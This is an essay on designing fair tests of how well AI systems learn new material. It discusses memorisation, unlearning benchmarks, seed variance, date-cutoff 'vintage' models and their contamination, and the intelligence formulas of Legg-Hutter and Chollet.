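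With real text, memorisation rose until the model reached its capacity, then fell as the model began to rely on general patterns. Morris and colleagues also gave models the first half of a passage and checked whether they completed it exactly. When the training set was large enough, they did so at nearly the same rate for new passages as for training passages. Exact completions are therefore evidence of memorisation only if they are more frequent than for comparable text outside the training set.

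The result of a learning test depends heavily on the choice of reference model. If a lesson teaches multiplication and the reference model can already multiply, the method will classify this skill as generalisation and count almost none of it as memorised, even if the copy learned it entirely from the lesson. Morris and colleagues note that their definition includes Feldman and Zhang's kind of comparison if the reference is another model of the same family. An examiner could use an untaught copy of the base model as the reference, and the saving in bits would then include both the details the taught copy had memorised and the rules it had learned.

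### Invented authors and invented facts

Random digits are good for proving that information came from a lesson, but they are a poor imitation of what people learn. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 fictional authors and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all the pairs and then tested *unlearning* methods, which are meant to remove chosen information from a model without retraining it from the start.

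Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 on questions about people who didn't exist before fine-tuning, and 0.98 afterwards. The first score is so high because the measure, ROUGE-L, gives credit for each word of the correct answer that appears in the right order. One of the correct answers is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gives the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" still matches eight of the ten words. Anyone who assumed that the model would score zero before fine-tuning would greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

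Unlearning researchers face the reverse of the French quiz problem. A model may refuse to answer questions about a person, or answer them wrongly, while still retaining the information. Maini and colleagues therefore divide the average probability the model assigns to several false answers by the probability it assigns to a reworded true one, after adjusting for length. They compare the result with that of a model fine-tuned only on the other people in the dataset, which never learned the information.

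This comparison was very sensitive. When one Llama model had been trained on 20 of the authors and another hadn't, a statistical test comparing their results gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the difference was extremely unlikely to be due to chance. By contrast, Llama-2-7B and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-1.5 had very similar results after training on the same authors, with a p-value of 0.90. When the task was to forget just two authors, none of the four unlearning methods made a model resemble one that had never been trained on them.

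*TOFU* has since become the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025). Its popularity makes it less suitable for testing learning, because newer models' pretraining data may include these authors.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, taught invented facts in a more natural way, by resuming pretraining from saved versions of OLMo with a few made-up passages mixed in. One passage described the government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. Some passages appeared once, some ten times verbatim, and some ten times in different words.

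For each passage, the researchers wrote 15 incomplete sentences and measured the probability the model gave to the right ending after every step of training. Five of the sentences came straight from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences. The probability rose immediately after each time the model saw the passage, then fell until the next time. It rose most for the exact sentences and least for those that required combining information. When the model saw the passage in different words each time, the probability rose almost as much for paraphrases as for exact sentences.

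Identical repetition produced larger gains but faster forgetting, and it had little advantage left by the end of the experiment. Forgetting followed a logarithmic curve, so a model lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. An examiner who tests one copy right after its lesson and another a thousand steps later could mistake forgetting for a difference in learning ability.

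Chang and colleagues measured gains relative to the same model before the lesson, and didn't subtract the change in a copy given a different lesson. This hardly matters for exact sentences about Zorgon, but it might for sentences that combine facts. One of these ends with "democratic system", a phrase that could become more likely after any passage about political reform. A copy trained on a passage about an equally fictitious government of Venus would show how much of the gain depended on the facts about Mars.

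For such experiments, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) created *FictionalQA*, a set of imitation web pages about invented events, with matching questions. They designed it to separate learning a fact from memorising the text that states it. They also describe having difficulty making synthetic fiction realistic, as did Maini and colleagues. In Maini and colleagues' first attempt, GPT-4 gave most of the invented authors birth dates between 1970 and 1980, often in August, and filled their book titles with words like "whispers" and "echoes". A model that had already learned these patterns could guess some of the answers without being taught them.

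### How much copies differ by chance

Two models trained on the same data still differ, because training involves random choices. A number called the *seed* determines these choices, which include the order of the examples and, for a model trained from scratch, its starting parameters. Copies of a frozen base model start with the same parameters, but fine-tuning can still make them diverge.

Feldman and Zhang trained an image model 100 times on the same 50,000 pictures. Its accuracy on the full set of 10,000 test images averaged 76.06 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. On 888 of those images, chosen because they depended on particular training examples, the standard deviation was 1.32 points, so two such models would typically differ by nearly 2 points. A 2-point lead on a similar test would therefore mean very little, but a 45-point lead would be far too large for the random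 seed to explain.

*PolyPythias* (2025) examines how random seeds affect language model training, with ten runs at each of five model sizes. It concludes that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. Chang and colleagues also found an exception: an early version of their one-billion-parameter model learned much more erratically than later versions. Reinforcement learning can be less stable. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues on random rewards, one run out of 16 accounted for nearly all of one model's gain. An examiner who trained only one copy per lesson could easily have misjudged the gain, either by drawing that run or by missing it.

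The number of copies an examiner needs depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues considered training just two models that differed in one document, but the randomness of a single training run would have hidden the document's effect. They instead trained 400 models, split them into separate groups, and compared the document rankings from each group. The rankings began to agree closely with about 96 models per group and were very stable at 192.

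The study needed so many copies because it scored each document separately. An examiner mostly wants to know the effect of a whole lesson and can average over its questions, so two copies and a long quiz can be nearly as informative as 400 copies and a single question. Suppose copies have an even chance of getting any question right, and their answers vary independently. With one question and 400 copies, of which 100 had the lesson, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' scores is about 6 percentage points. With 100 questions and two copies, one of which had the lesson, it is about 7 points.

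Assuming independence is optimistic, because a lucky seed may improve all of a copy's answers together. The crossover formula removes an advantage that applies equally to both quizzes, but not one that makes a copy unusually good at learning its own lesson. Detecting that second kind of advantage requires training more copies on the same lesson. Morris and colleagues used five seeds per setting in their experiments with random sequences. Five also seems a sensible minimum for a learning test, with more if the scores vary widely.

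*TRAP* (2026), a privacy study, comes close to the crossover design. It splits a dataset into two halves, trains one model on each half by the same method, and compares the probabilities the two models give a piece of text that only one of them has seen. The comparison is right on average, but the result from a single pair of models is noisy because it depends on how the data happened to be split and on the randomness of training.

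### When fine-tuning can replace retraining

Training every copy from scratch would establish what each one had seen, but it is very expensive. The main experiment in *Hubble* (2025) has only eight models, one for each combination of model size (one or eight billion parameters), amount of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens), and whether text was specially inserted into that data.

| Study | Models trained | What they were for |
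|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Zhang | 2,000 for ImageNet, 4,000 for a smaller dataset | a memorisation score for every image |
| Zhang and colleagues | 400 for each text collection | a memorisation score for every document |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 96 | storage capacity |
| *PolyPythias* | 50 | differences between seeds |
| *Hubble* | 8 in the main experiment | the effect of inserted text on large models |

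The computation needed to train a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on a lesson of one million tokens would therefore take about 500,000 times less computation than training it on 500 billion. Maini and colleagues rejected a proposal to evaluate unlearning with more than 500 copies because it would require too much computation for language models, but they ran all their own fine-tuning experiments on two graphics processors.

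Other researchers save money by not training a second model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines many pretraining experiments in a single run and reuses Chang and colleagues' invented facts. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model's performance on unseen strings to estimate how it would have done on a similarly common training string if it had not trained on it. This works well if the same random process generated both the training strings and the unseen ones. With natural text, it is hard to be sure the unseen strings are equally easy.

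Fine-tuned copies are a good substitute for fully retrained ones only if the base model has never seen the lesson. Feldman and Zhang found this when looking for a faster way to calculate their scores. They trained one image model on the entire dataset, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on each random subset of the images. This was 720 times faster, but it found just 38 training images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole model.

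They concluded that most of the memorisation happens before the last layer. In a learning test, this would count as a contaminated base. The frozen layers had already been trained on the photographs a copy was supposed to have missed, so that copy did about as well as one that trained on them. The accuracies on new images fit this explanation. Models that retrained completely on 70 percent of the data averaged 72.3 percent, while those that retrained only the last layer on 70 percent of the data averaged 75.8 percent, almost the same as the original model's 75.9.

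The same limitation applies to questions about pretraining. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is possible to tell which documents a model had trained on. The method involved training many reference models of up to a billion parameters, because methods that need less compute, including ones based on fine-tuning, have reportedly proved brittle. Even so, in practical settings it scored a training document higher than an unseen one less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One document among billions of tokens has little effect on a model, so an examiner will get a much clearer result by teaching the material after pretraining and repeating it.

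Researchers can fine-tune copies of a base model to measure how well it learns, but to find out what made it a good or bad learner, they have to compare different base models. Chang and colleagues trained several versions of OLMo on the same invented passages, and the seven-billion-parameter version gained more from each exposure than the one-billion-parameter version. More pretraining made no clear difference. The same model picked up new facts no more readily after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion, although it knew far more by then.

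## Choosing a base and lessons whose content the system cannot already know

Comparing bases is fair only if the examiner has some idea of what each one knew before its lesson. The examiner can choose a base that knows very little, but it may be too weak to learn anything interesting. Alternatively, the examiner can choose lessons that no base could have known about, but these may be so arbitrary that they contain nothing to understand.

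### Starting from nothing

Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, takes the first option almost to its limit. He lists twelve requirements that he thinks any system with human-level general intelligence must meet, and provides a free set of tests, AGITB, with one test for each requirement. At each step, the system receives ten bits instead of words or pictures and predicts the next ten. The bits mean nothing outside the test, so pretraining on ordinary data should help little.

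The first requirement is an *uninformed start*, which means that every instance of the system begins in the same state, with no information about its environment beyond the built-in tendencies it needs for learning. The next few requirements concern memory. The same inputs must always lead to the same state, each input must leave a permanent trace, and changing the order of the inputs must change the result. The system may learn a repeating sequence only if no bit is on twice in a row, because neurons need a pause after firing. It must be able to learn any permitted sequence of two inputs, but it must eventually run out of capacity, so that there is some longer sequence it cannot learn.

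The remaining requirements are closer to what most people would call learning. The system must adjust when a rhythm changes from seven steps to eight, learn some sequences faster than others, and learn the same sequence at different speeds depending on its experience. It must also cope with a familiar sequence that has one bit wrong, apply a rule to a case it hasn't met, and stay fast as its history grows. To pass, it must meet all twelve requirements. The tests with random inputs run 5,000 times each, and a single failure fails the system.

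Several of the tests compare copies of a system, much as the remedy does. In the test with the wrong bit, one copy of an experienced system learns a random sequence of seven inputs and another copy doesn't. Both then see the sequence with one bit flipped at the end. The taught copy must correctly predict what comes next more often than the untaught one over 20 such sequences.

In the test of generalisation, the taught copy sees patterns that appear, move one place to the right at each step and then stop. It then sees a new pattern, 0001001000. To pass, it must predict 0000100100, which a fresh copy must fail to predict. Šprogar admits that a designer could build the shift into the system, which would then pass without learning the rule from its lesson. Since a fresh copy has to fail, the built-in shift would have to stay unused until the lesson, like the French in the French program.

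The test of the uninformed start can't detect this. It checks only that fresh instances behave alike, and Šprogar points out that such a comparison can't reveal knowledge they all share. A large language model would pass because its copies are identical, even though it starts with far more knowledge than the requirement is meant to allow. The frozen base in the remedy already guarantees identical copies, so this test would add nothing.

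Šprogar also tried to beat his own tests. He combined a small neural network, statistics about which bits follow which, a switch between the two, and a preference for the shortest shift of the whole input that explains what just happened. After he tuned it against its failures, this system passed all twelve tests. None of its parts refers to any test, but he says that it isn't intelligent in any meaningful sense. Its preference for shifts builds in much of what the lesson was supposed to teach. Ten bits in a row allow at most 19 shifts, counting left, right and no movement, so the lesson has to supply only about four bits of information to pick one. He concludes that passing is meaningful only if the designer didn't know the tests, and that nobody has yet reported such a pass.

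### What a blank base costs

AGITB tests only behaviour. An examiner who can also look inside a base can better check that it is blank. If the base is an untrained neural network, the examiner can draw its starting parameters at random, so they can't contain any facts. Any prior knowledge must then be in the code, which may be short enough to read. Nobody can check a trained language model this way, because its knowledge is spread over billions of parameters.

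Reading the code won't settle every case. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, so from the start they treat a pattern and its shifted copy in much the same way. People might disagree about whether this is an assumption about the world or part of the architecture. Šprogar expects the same argument about a built-in shift, and replies that the shift is the rule the test is about. That seems the right way to decide, because whether a built-in tendency spoils a lesson depends on what the lesson is supposed to teach.

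A blank base may hardly learn at all. Šprogar tried a small network that started from a fixed state and learned from each input as it arrived. After a long random history, it could lose the ability to learn even sequences of two inputs, and it never generalised the shift. An untrained language model would do no better with a page of French, since it couldn't read the page or the quiz until the examiner had trained it on a large amount of text, and then it would no longer be blank. Šprogar says that adult humans don't meet the requirement of an uninformed start either.

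A pretrained base can read a lesson in ordinary English and answer questions about it, which allows much richer lessons. But its score depends on what it absorbed beforehand as well as on how it learns. For most purposes I would still choose a pretrained base and put the effort into the lessons, because the base cannot already know content that is drawn at random. A blank base is worth its drawbacks when the question is whether a system can discover a whole kind of pattern, such as words made of meaningful parts, that appears millions of times in every pretrained model's training data.

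### Models whose training text stops at a certain year

Several teams have built models in between by training them only on text from before a certain date. Such a model can read but shouldn't know about later events or discoveries. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call these "vintage" models, a phrase they credit to Owain Evans. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913.

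Older and smaller examples exist. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which was trained on books from 1880 to 1914 in 90 hours, at an estimated cost of $1,440. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models of pre-1918 Polish. It also lists other model families, including Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. An examiner could teach the same material to two versions from a series like ChronoGPT, one from just before an event and one from just after it. The difference in their first scores would show how much the later version already knew, though the extra year of text may change other things too.

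Luo and colleagues compared several of these models with two modern ones. ARC-Easy is a set of multiple-choice school science questions and is unrelated to ARC-AGI. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Model | Text ends by | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
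| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

So talkie needed about eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, an early modern model, to reach a similar level. Bad scans are one likely reason. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, models trained on old text from conventional scanning software reached 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same text. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

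The tests are also unfair to the old models. Luo and colleagues chose HellaSwag scenes with timeless subjects and rewrote them in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. An examiner comparing a dated base with a modern one would therefore have to write each lesson in a style both can read, or the comparison would partly measure familiarity with the style.

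In the experiment closest to a learning test, Levine and colleagues tested talkie's family of models on programming in Python, a language that didn't exist in 1930. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture, one on old text and the other on web pages. They then showed each model a few short Python programs and asked it to write new ones. The old-text models did far worse than the models trained on web pages, but improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that moves it back by changing a plus sign to a minus.

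Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions. The evidence is thin, because they counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. A model that gets a problem right in only 3 percent of its attempts will meet that standard 95 percent of the time. A model that copies the example with small random changes might also sometimes produce the minus sign by chance. It would help to know how often the model makes the same change when the question doesn't call for an inverse. Still, if no Python had leaked into its training text, the model must have learned whatever it knew about Python from the examples.

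### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues report several cases of contamination in the same post that describes vintage models as free of it by construction. An earlier, smaller version of talkie clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter model contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

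Later text gets in through wrong dates and through additions to old books, such as modern introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The catalogue had dated each publication by the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter. Better scanning software can add to the problem. Levine and colleagues found that scanning systems based on modern AI models sometimes insert modern facts into the pages they transcribe.

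Training a model to hold a conversation can also expose it to modern influence. Levine and colleagues used one modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers and another, Claude Opus 4.6, to chat with it, and they concede that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. The smaller version answered in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training TypewriterLM only on answers whose words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A model's name can also mislead. According to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base includes some data from after 1900, which is why this separate version exists.

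To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events. Under strict marking, a model had to give the right year and correct information beyond what was in the question. After its conversational training, talkie met this standard for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 later ones. When the markers ignored the year, it answered correctly for 0.9 percent of the later events, or about nine. Under strict marking, the better version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for 6.2 percent of the events before its own cutoff and one of the 1,168 later ones (0.1 percent).

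TypewriterLM also couldn't answer most questions about its own period, so these rates are less reassuring than they look. If it recalls leaked events as rarely as it recalls events from before its cutoff, one visible leak suggests about 16 in the training text. The true number could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears fewer times than one from before the cutoff, which would make it harder to recall. An examiner who relies on such questions to show that a base is clean repeats the mistake made with the first French quiz.

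Leakage matters only if the lesson is about real events, so it can't affect a table of invented words drawn after the freeze.

### Whether a model from 1911 could reach relativity

The best-known proposal for using a dated base comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In February 2026, Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quoted him as saying he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, meaning artificial general intelligence. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he gives no cutoff year and asks whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

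*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions Machina Mirabilis, a recent attempt at such a test. The dated models in the table above look far too weak for it, since even talkie gets 44 percent of easy school science questions wrong.

Even if a much stronger model succeeded, the examiner would have reasons to doubt the result. The cutoff year matters because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, so a system trained on text up to then would begin with some of his most important ideas. Success would also be hard to trust if even a few later pages about relativity had leaked into the training text. The designers also know the answer, and they choose the texts and prompts. If they reward the system for promising ideas, the rewards can lead it towards the theory they have in mind. This is a practical concern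 because the GPT-1900 version trained only on pre-1900 text is an early stage in a series that ends with one described on its model card as "discovery RL".

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists what Einstein started from, including the constant speed of light, the behaviour of falling bodies and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. An examiner could strengthen the test by keeping some of this evidence out of the base, teaching different parts of it to different copies, and seeing which copies get closer to Einstein's theory. If a copy that never learned about falling bodies or Mercury's orbit produced the full theory as readily as the others, leakage would be a better explanation than discovery. But only a handful of discoveries suit this kind of test so well, and the answers to all of them are famous.

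### Disguising old material and finding new material

Most examiners will use an ordinary modern model, whose training text covers nearly every discovery. They might try to disguise the subject by changing the names. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind with an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The model had to identify which of two rival accounts, such as relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, reinterpreted the known facts. The experiment used three historical cases and two invented ones, with 12 trials of each.

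The model chose correctly in 87 percent of trials when it saw the real names and in 48 percent when the researchers had replaced them, about the rate expected from guessing. So it had mostly been recognising the stories. The exception was relativity, where it got all 12 trials right even without the names because it could identify the subject from the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2). On quasicrystals, replacing the names reduced its score from 12 right answers to six. An examiner cannot reliably tell in advance which subjects contain such a recognisable formula.

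Another option is to find real material that the model has hardly seen. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave language models a word list, some translated sentences and material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, then asked them to translate into and out of the language. The results were promising, but the models did worse than a person who had learned from the same materials.

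*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) separated the book's example sentences, which come with translations, from its explanations of how the language works. Almost all of the improvement came from the examples, which suggests that the models did not learn mainly by reading about grammar, as an adult student might.

The gain still reflects real learning, since the lesson is the obvious source of the Kalamang words. But it is evidence that the models can match new sentences to translated ones, which is a different skill from applying a written rule. To test whether a model can apply written rules, an examiner should give one copy the examples, another the explanations and a third the whole book, then compare all three with an untaught copy. The untaught copy matters because the base will know Indonesian, which may share some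 words with Kalamang.

A crossover would also need a second language that is equally obscure and about as difficult, and few such languages have a good grammar book. Invented worlds are not scarce in this way. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, to see if they can find simple theories that explain those worlds. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* also uses invented worlds, and divides the process of getting from observation to theory into four steps, each with its own test. One step is to restate a regularity in a form that somebody else could apply. A single score would not show that a copy predicts well but fails at this step.

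### Generating environments at random

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test that could produce such worlds automatically. They wanted it to work for any system, from the very slow and incapable to those far beyond human ability. The test-taker, which they call an agent, interacts with an *environment*. At each step, the environment gives the agent a reward and an observation, such as a pattern of lights, and the agent chooses an action. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to work out what to do from the rewards.

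The difficulty of an environment is based on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. An environment that rewards the agent for always pressing the left button needs a very short program. One that rewards the left button after two red lights, except when the agent has just pressed the right one, needs a longer program. No method can calculate this length in every case, so a practical test needs a substitute that a computer can calculate.

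Legg and Hutter had defined intelligence as average success over environments, with much more weight on the simple ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gave complex environments more influence, and added conditions to make a short test informative. The environments have to separate good agents from bad ones, react immediately to what the agent does, and be balanced, so that some don't simply give more reward than others. The test also adapts, giving harder environments to agents that do well and easier ones to agents that do badly. The examiner can stop at any time and have an estimate of the agent's ability, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

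This supplies unlimited new lessons, which the examiner can draw after freezing the base. If the difficulty adapted to each copy separately, two copies would end up in environments of different difficulty, and the crossover comparison would no longer balance. It would be better to use a spare copy to find a suitable level, then draw environments at that level for the others.

A more basic weakness of the easy levels is that they have so few possible environments. Only 1,024 programs are ten bits long, so a level built from them can contain at most 1,024 environments. A designer who knew how the examiner generates environments could work through all of them beforehand and store the best way to act in each. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit programs, which makes it much harder to prepare for them one by one.

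### Picking one rule out of 1,024

A simpler example shows how much a system can gain from a prepared list. A panel has eight switches and a lamp, and a hidden rule determines which of the 256 possible settings turn the lamp on. The lesson gives the results for some settings, and the quiz covers the others. Suppose the designer has stored 1,024 rules in the base, and after the freeze the examiner happens to draw the hidden rule from the same 1,024. Complete tables for all of them take up only 32 kilobytes.

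If the rules have nothing in common, each example eliminates about half of the remaining rules. After 15 examples, the chance that any wrong rule still fits is about 3 percent. The copy can then answer all 241 other questions correctly. A second copy with a different rule does equally well on its own panel and badly on the first copy's, so L is high, even for settings that the lesson left out. By the standards used so far, this is an excellent result.

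This is real learning, as it was with the stored tables of word meanings. But picking one rule out of 1,024 takes only ten bits, while a full description of the lamp's behaviour takes 256, so the lesson supplied ten bits and the base already had the other 246. The same is true on a smaller scale of Šprogar's shifting patterns, and to some extent of any language model that recognises a familiar task from a few examples.

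The examiner might be suspicious if the system learns quickly, because a learner without the list would need more examples. But a base can imitate slower learning, as the pretender that reads its lesson first can. The examiner can still report the size of the family along with the score. "It answered 241 new questions correctly after choosing among 1,024 rules" is a much more modest claim than "it worked out a rule from 15 examples", and it describes the same event.

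### How wide the family should be

One response is to draw the rule from a larger family. The table shows four families for the same panel. Each example gives at most one bit of information, because the lamp is either on or off, so identifying a rule takes at least as many examples as the number of bits needed to choose it.

| Possible rules | Number of rules | Fewest examples needed | Settings left to predict |
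|---|---|---|---|
| a list of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 246 |
| any rule that uses three switches or fewer | 12,506 | 14 | 242 |
| any rule that uses five switches or fewer | about 240 billion | 38 | 218 |
| any rule at all | about 10⁷⁷ | 256 | 0 |

In practice a learner will need more than the minimum, because some examples repeat what others have already shown.

The last row cannot be used to test generalisation. If the examiner tosses a coin to decide the result for each of the 256 settings and the lesson shows 255 of them, two rules fit the lesson equally well, one that turns the lamp on in the remaining setting and one that leaves it off, so nobody can do better than guess. The 100 invented words with random meanings had the same limitation.

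A learner therefore can't generalise unless it favours some rules over others before the lesson begins. An uninformed base would treat all 10⁷⁷ rules alike and stay at 50 percent on every setting it hadn't seen. Šprogar's first requirement exempts the built-in tendencies that a system needs in order to learn. So an examiner should accept a base that has preferences, as long as they don't already contain most of the lesson.

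The third row is a reasonable compromise. The lesson has to supply about 38 bits, too many to guess by luck, and most of the settings remain for testing whether the copy found the rule. A larger panel would allow a lesson with more bits and leave more settings for testing. The code for colours and animals is a similar compromise. Choosing one version of it takes about 44 bits, and plenty of untaught words remain for the quiz.

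Widening the family of rules increases how much the lesson has to teach, but it doesn't force the designer to build a versatile learner. The designer can still build in the form that all the rules share. If every rule uses at most five of the eight switches, for example, the program doesn't need to store all 240 billion rules. There are only 56 groups of five switches, and a short program can check each group for contradictions with the examples. That program would genuinely get its 38 bits from the lesson, but it would be no use for learning Kalamang or anything else.

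The examiner therefore also has to wait until after the freeze to choose the form of a copy's lessons, such as a panel of switches, an invented language or a world with strange physics. People who haven't worked with the designer should write the lessons, because two people from the same laboratory may think of the same puzzles. A designer can still prepare by building a system that copes with many kinds of rule, but that is hard to distinguish from making a better learner.

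## From a measure of learning to a measure of general intelligence

If a copy learns an invented language well, the examiner knows that its base can learn that kind of language, but the base may still be hopeless at board games. To measure general intelligence, the examiner has to repeat the experiment in many very different domains and record how much data each copy needed. The quizzes should focus on cases that the lessons left out.

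The examiner also has to combine the results. Legg and Hutter's formula for this gives a system credit for what it already knows, while Chollet's counts that knowledge against it.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter add up a system's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the system and Υ is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ in bits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

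Specialists do badly because the sum covers so many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have a high V for chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in the past.

The formula does not subtract the effect of prior knowledge. V includes rewards from the start, so a system that already knows what to do collects them while a learner is still experimenting. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the system earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, and the reward halves at every step. A system that misses the first five rewards while working this out can get only 1/32 of the total. The formula also doesn't measure how a system works inside, so a machine like Block's, with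 enough stored responses, would score as well as a real learner that behaved identically.

Nobody can calculate K exactly, so a practical test would have to approximate Υ from a sample of environments. K also depends on the *reference machine*, roughly the programming language in which the examiner measures program length. A different reference machine changes the weights and can reverse the ranking of two systems. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent systems, but they acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant solution.

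### Chollet's formula

Chollet averages over a chosen set of tasks, which he calls the scope:

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The sum covers every course of training that brings the system up to the required skill.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | the system's intelligence over the chosen scope |
| T | a task in the scope |
| θ | the level of skill that counts as solving the task |
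| ω | the value the examiner places on reaching that level |
| C | a curriculum, meaning everything the system meets in training |
| p(C) | the probability of that curriculum |
| GD | generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond its training examples |
| P | priors, or how much of the solution the system starts with |
| E | experience, or how much relevant new information it gets in training |

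Chollet defines the last three with program lengths. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, B the system before training, and R the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | B) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S with B as its input. Then:

P = [H(S) − H(S | B)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | R, B) / H(S)

He calculates E by adding up how much each step of training could reduce the missing part of the solution, then dividing the total by H(S).

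Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long and a base starts with 100 of them. If it takes in the other 900 without waste, P is 0.1 and E is 0.9. If GD is 0.5, the fraction GD / (P + E) is also 0.5. A slower base that has to see everything twice has an E of 1.8, which lowers the fraction to 0.26. A third base starts with 900 bits and needs only 100 more, so its P + E is again 1. Only a tenth of the solution was missing before training, so its GD, and therefore the fraction, can't be more than 0.1. In this example, prior knowledge lowers the score through GD and not through P + E, which stays the same because a base that starts with more has less to take in.

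The French program would score almost zero on this formula, however large its gain score, because P depends on what a system contains, even if the system hides it. But H is Kolmogorov complexity again, and an examiner would have to find the hidden French before counting it. Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill, to see which needed less experience.

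### A design with many domains

A practical test can approximate these quantities without calculating any program lengths. After the examiner freezes the base, people who have had no contact with its designer write lessons in, say, 20 domains. These could include an invented language, a panel of switches, a card game with new rules, the filing system of an imaginary office, and a small world with strange physics. For each domain, a physical source of randomness produces two versions of the lesson, A and B, equally difficult but different in content.

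Five copies of the base take each version, which makes 200 copies in all. The examiner saves each copy after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples and gives the quiz to a duplicate of the saved copy, so that the quiz can't teach the original anything. Every quiz consists of cases missing from the lessons, and the examiner marks it against both versions. For each domain and each amount of data, the learning score is:

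s = (own − other) / (100 − chance)

"Own" and "other" are the copies' average percentages on the version they studied and the version they didn't, and "chance" is what a guesser would get. A score of 0 means the content of the lesson made no difference, and a score of 1 means the copies got full marks on the version they studied and scored at chance on the other. If "other" is well above chance, the two versions may have too much in common, or somebody may have leaked the random draw.

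Two bases might produce these learning curves in one domain:

| Examples in the lesson | Base X | Base Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
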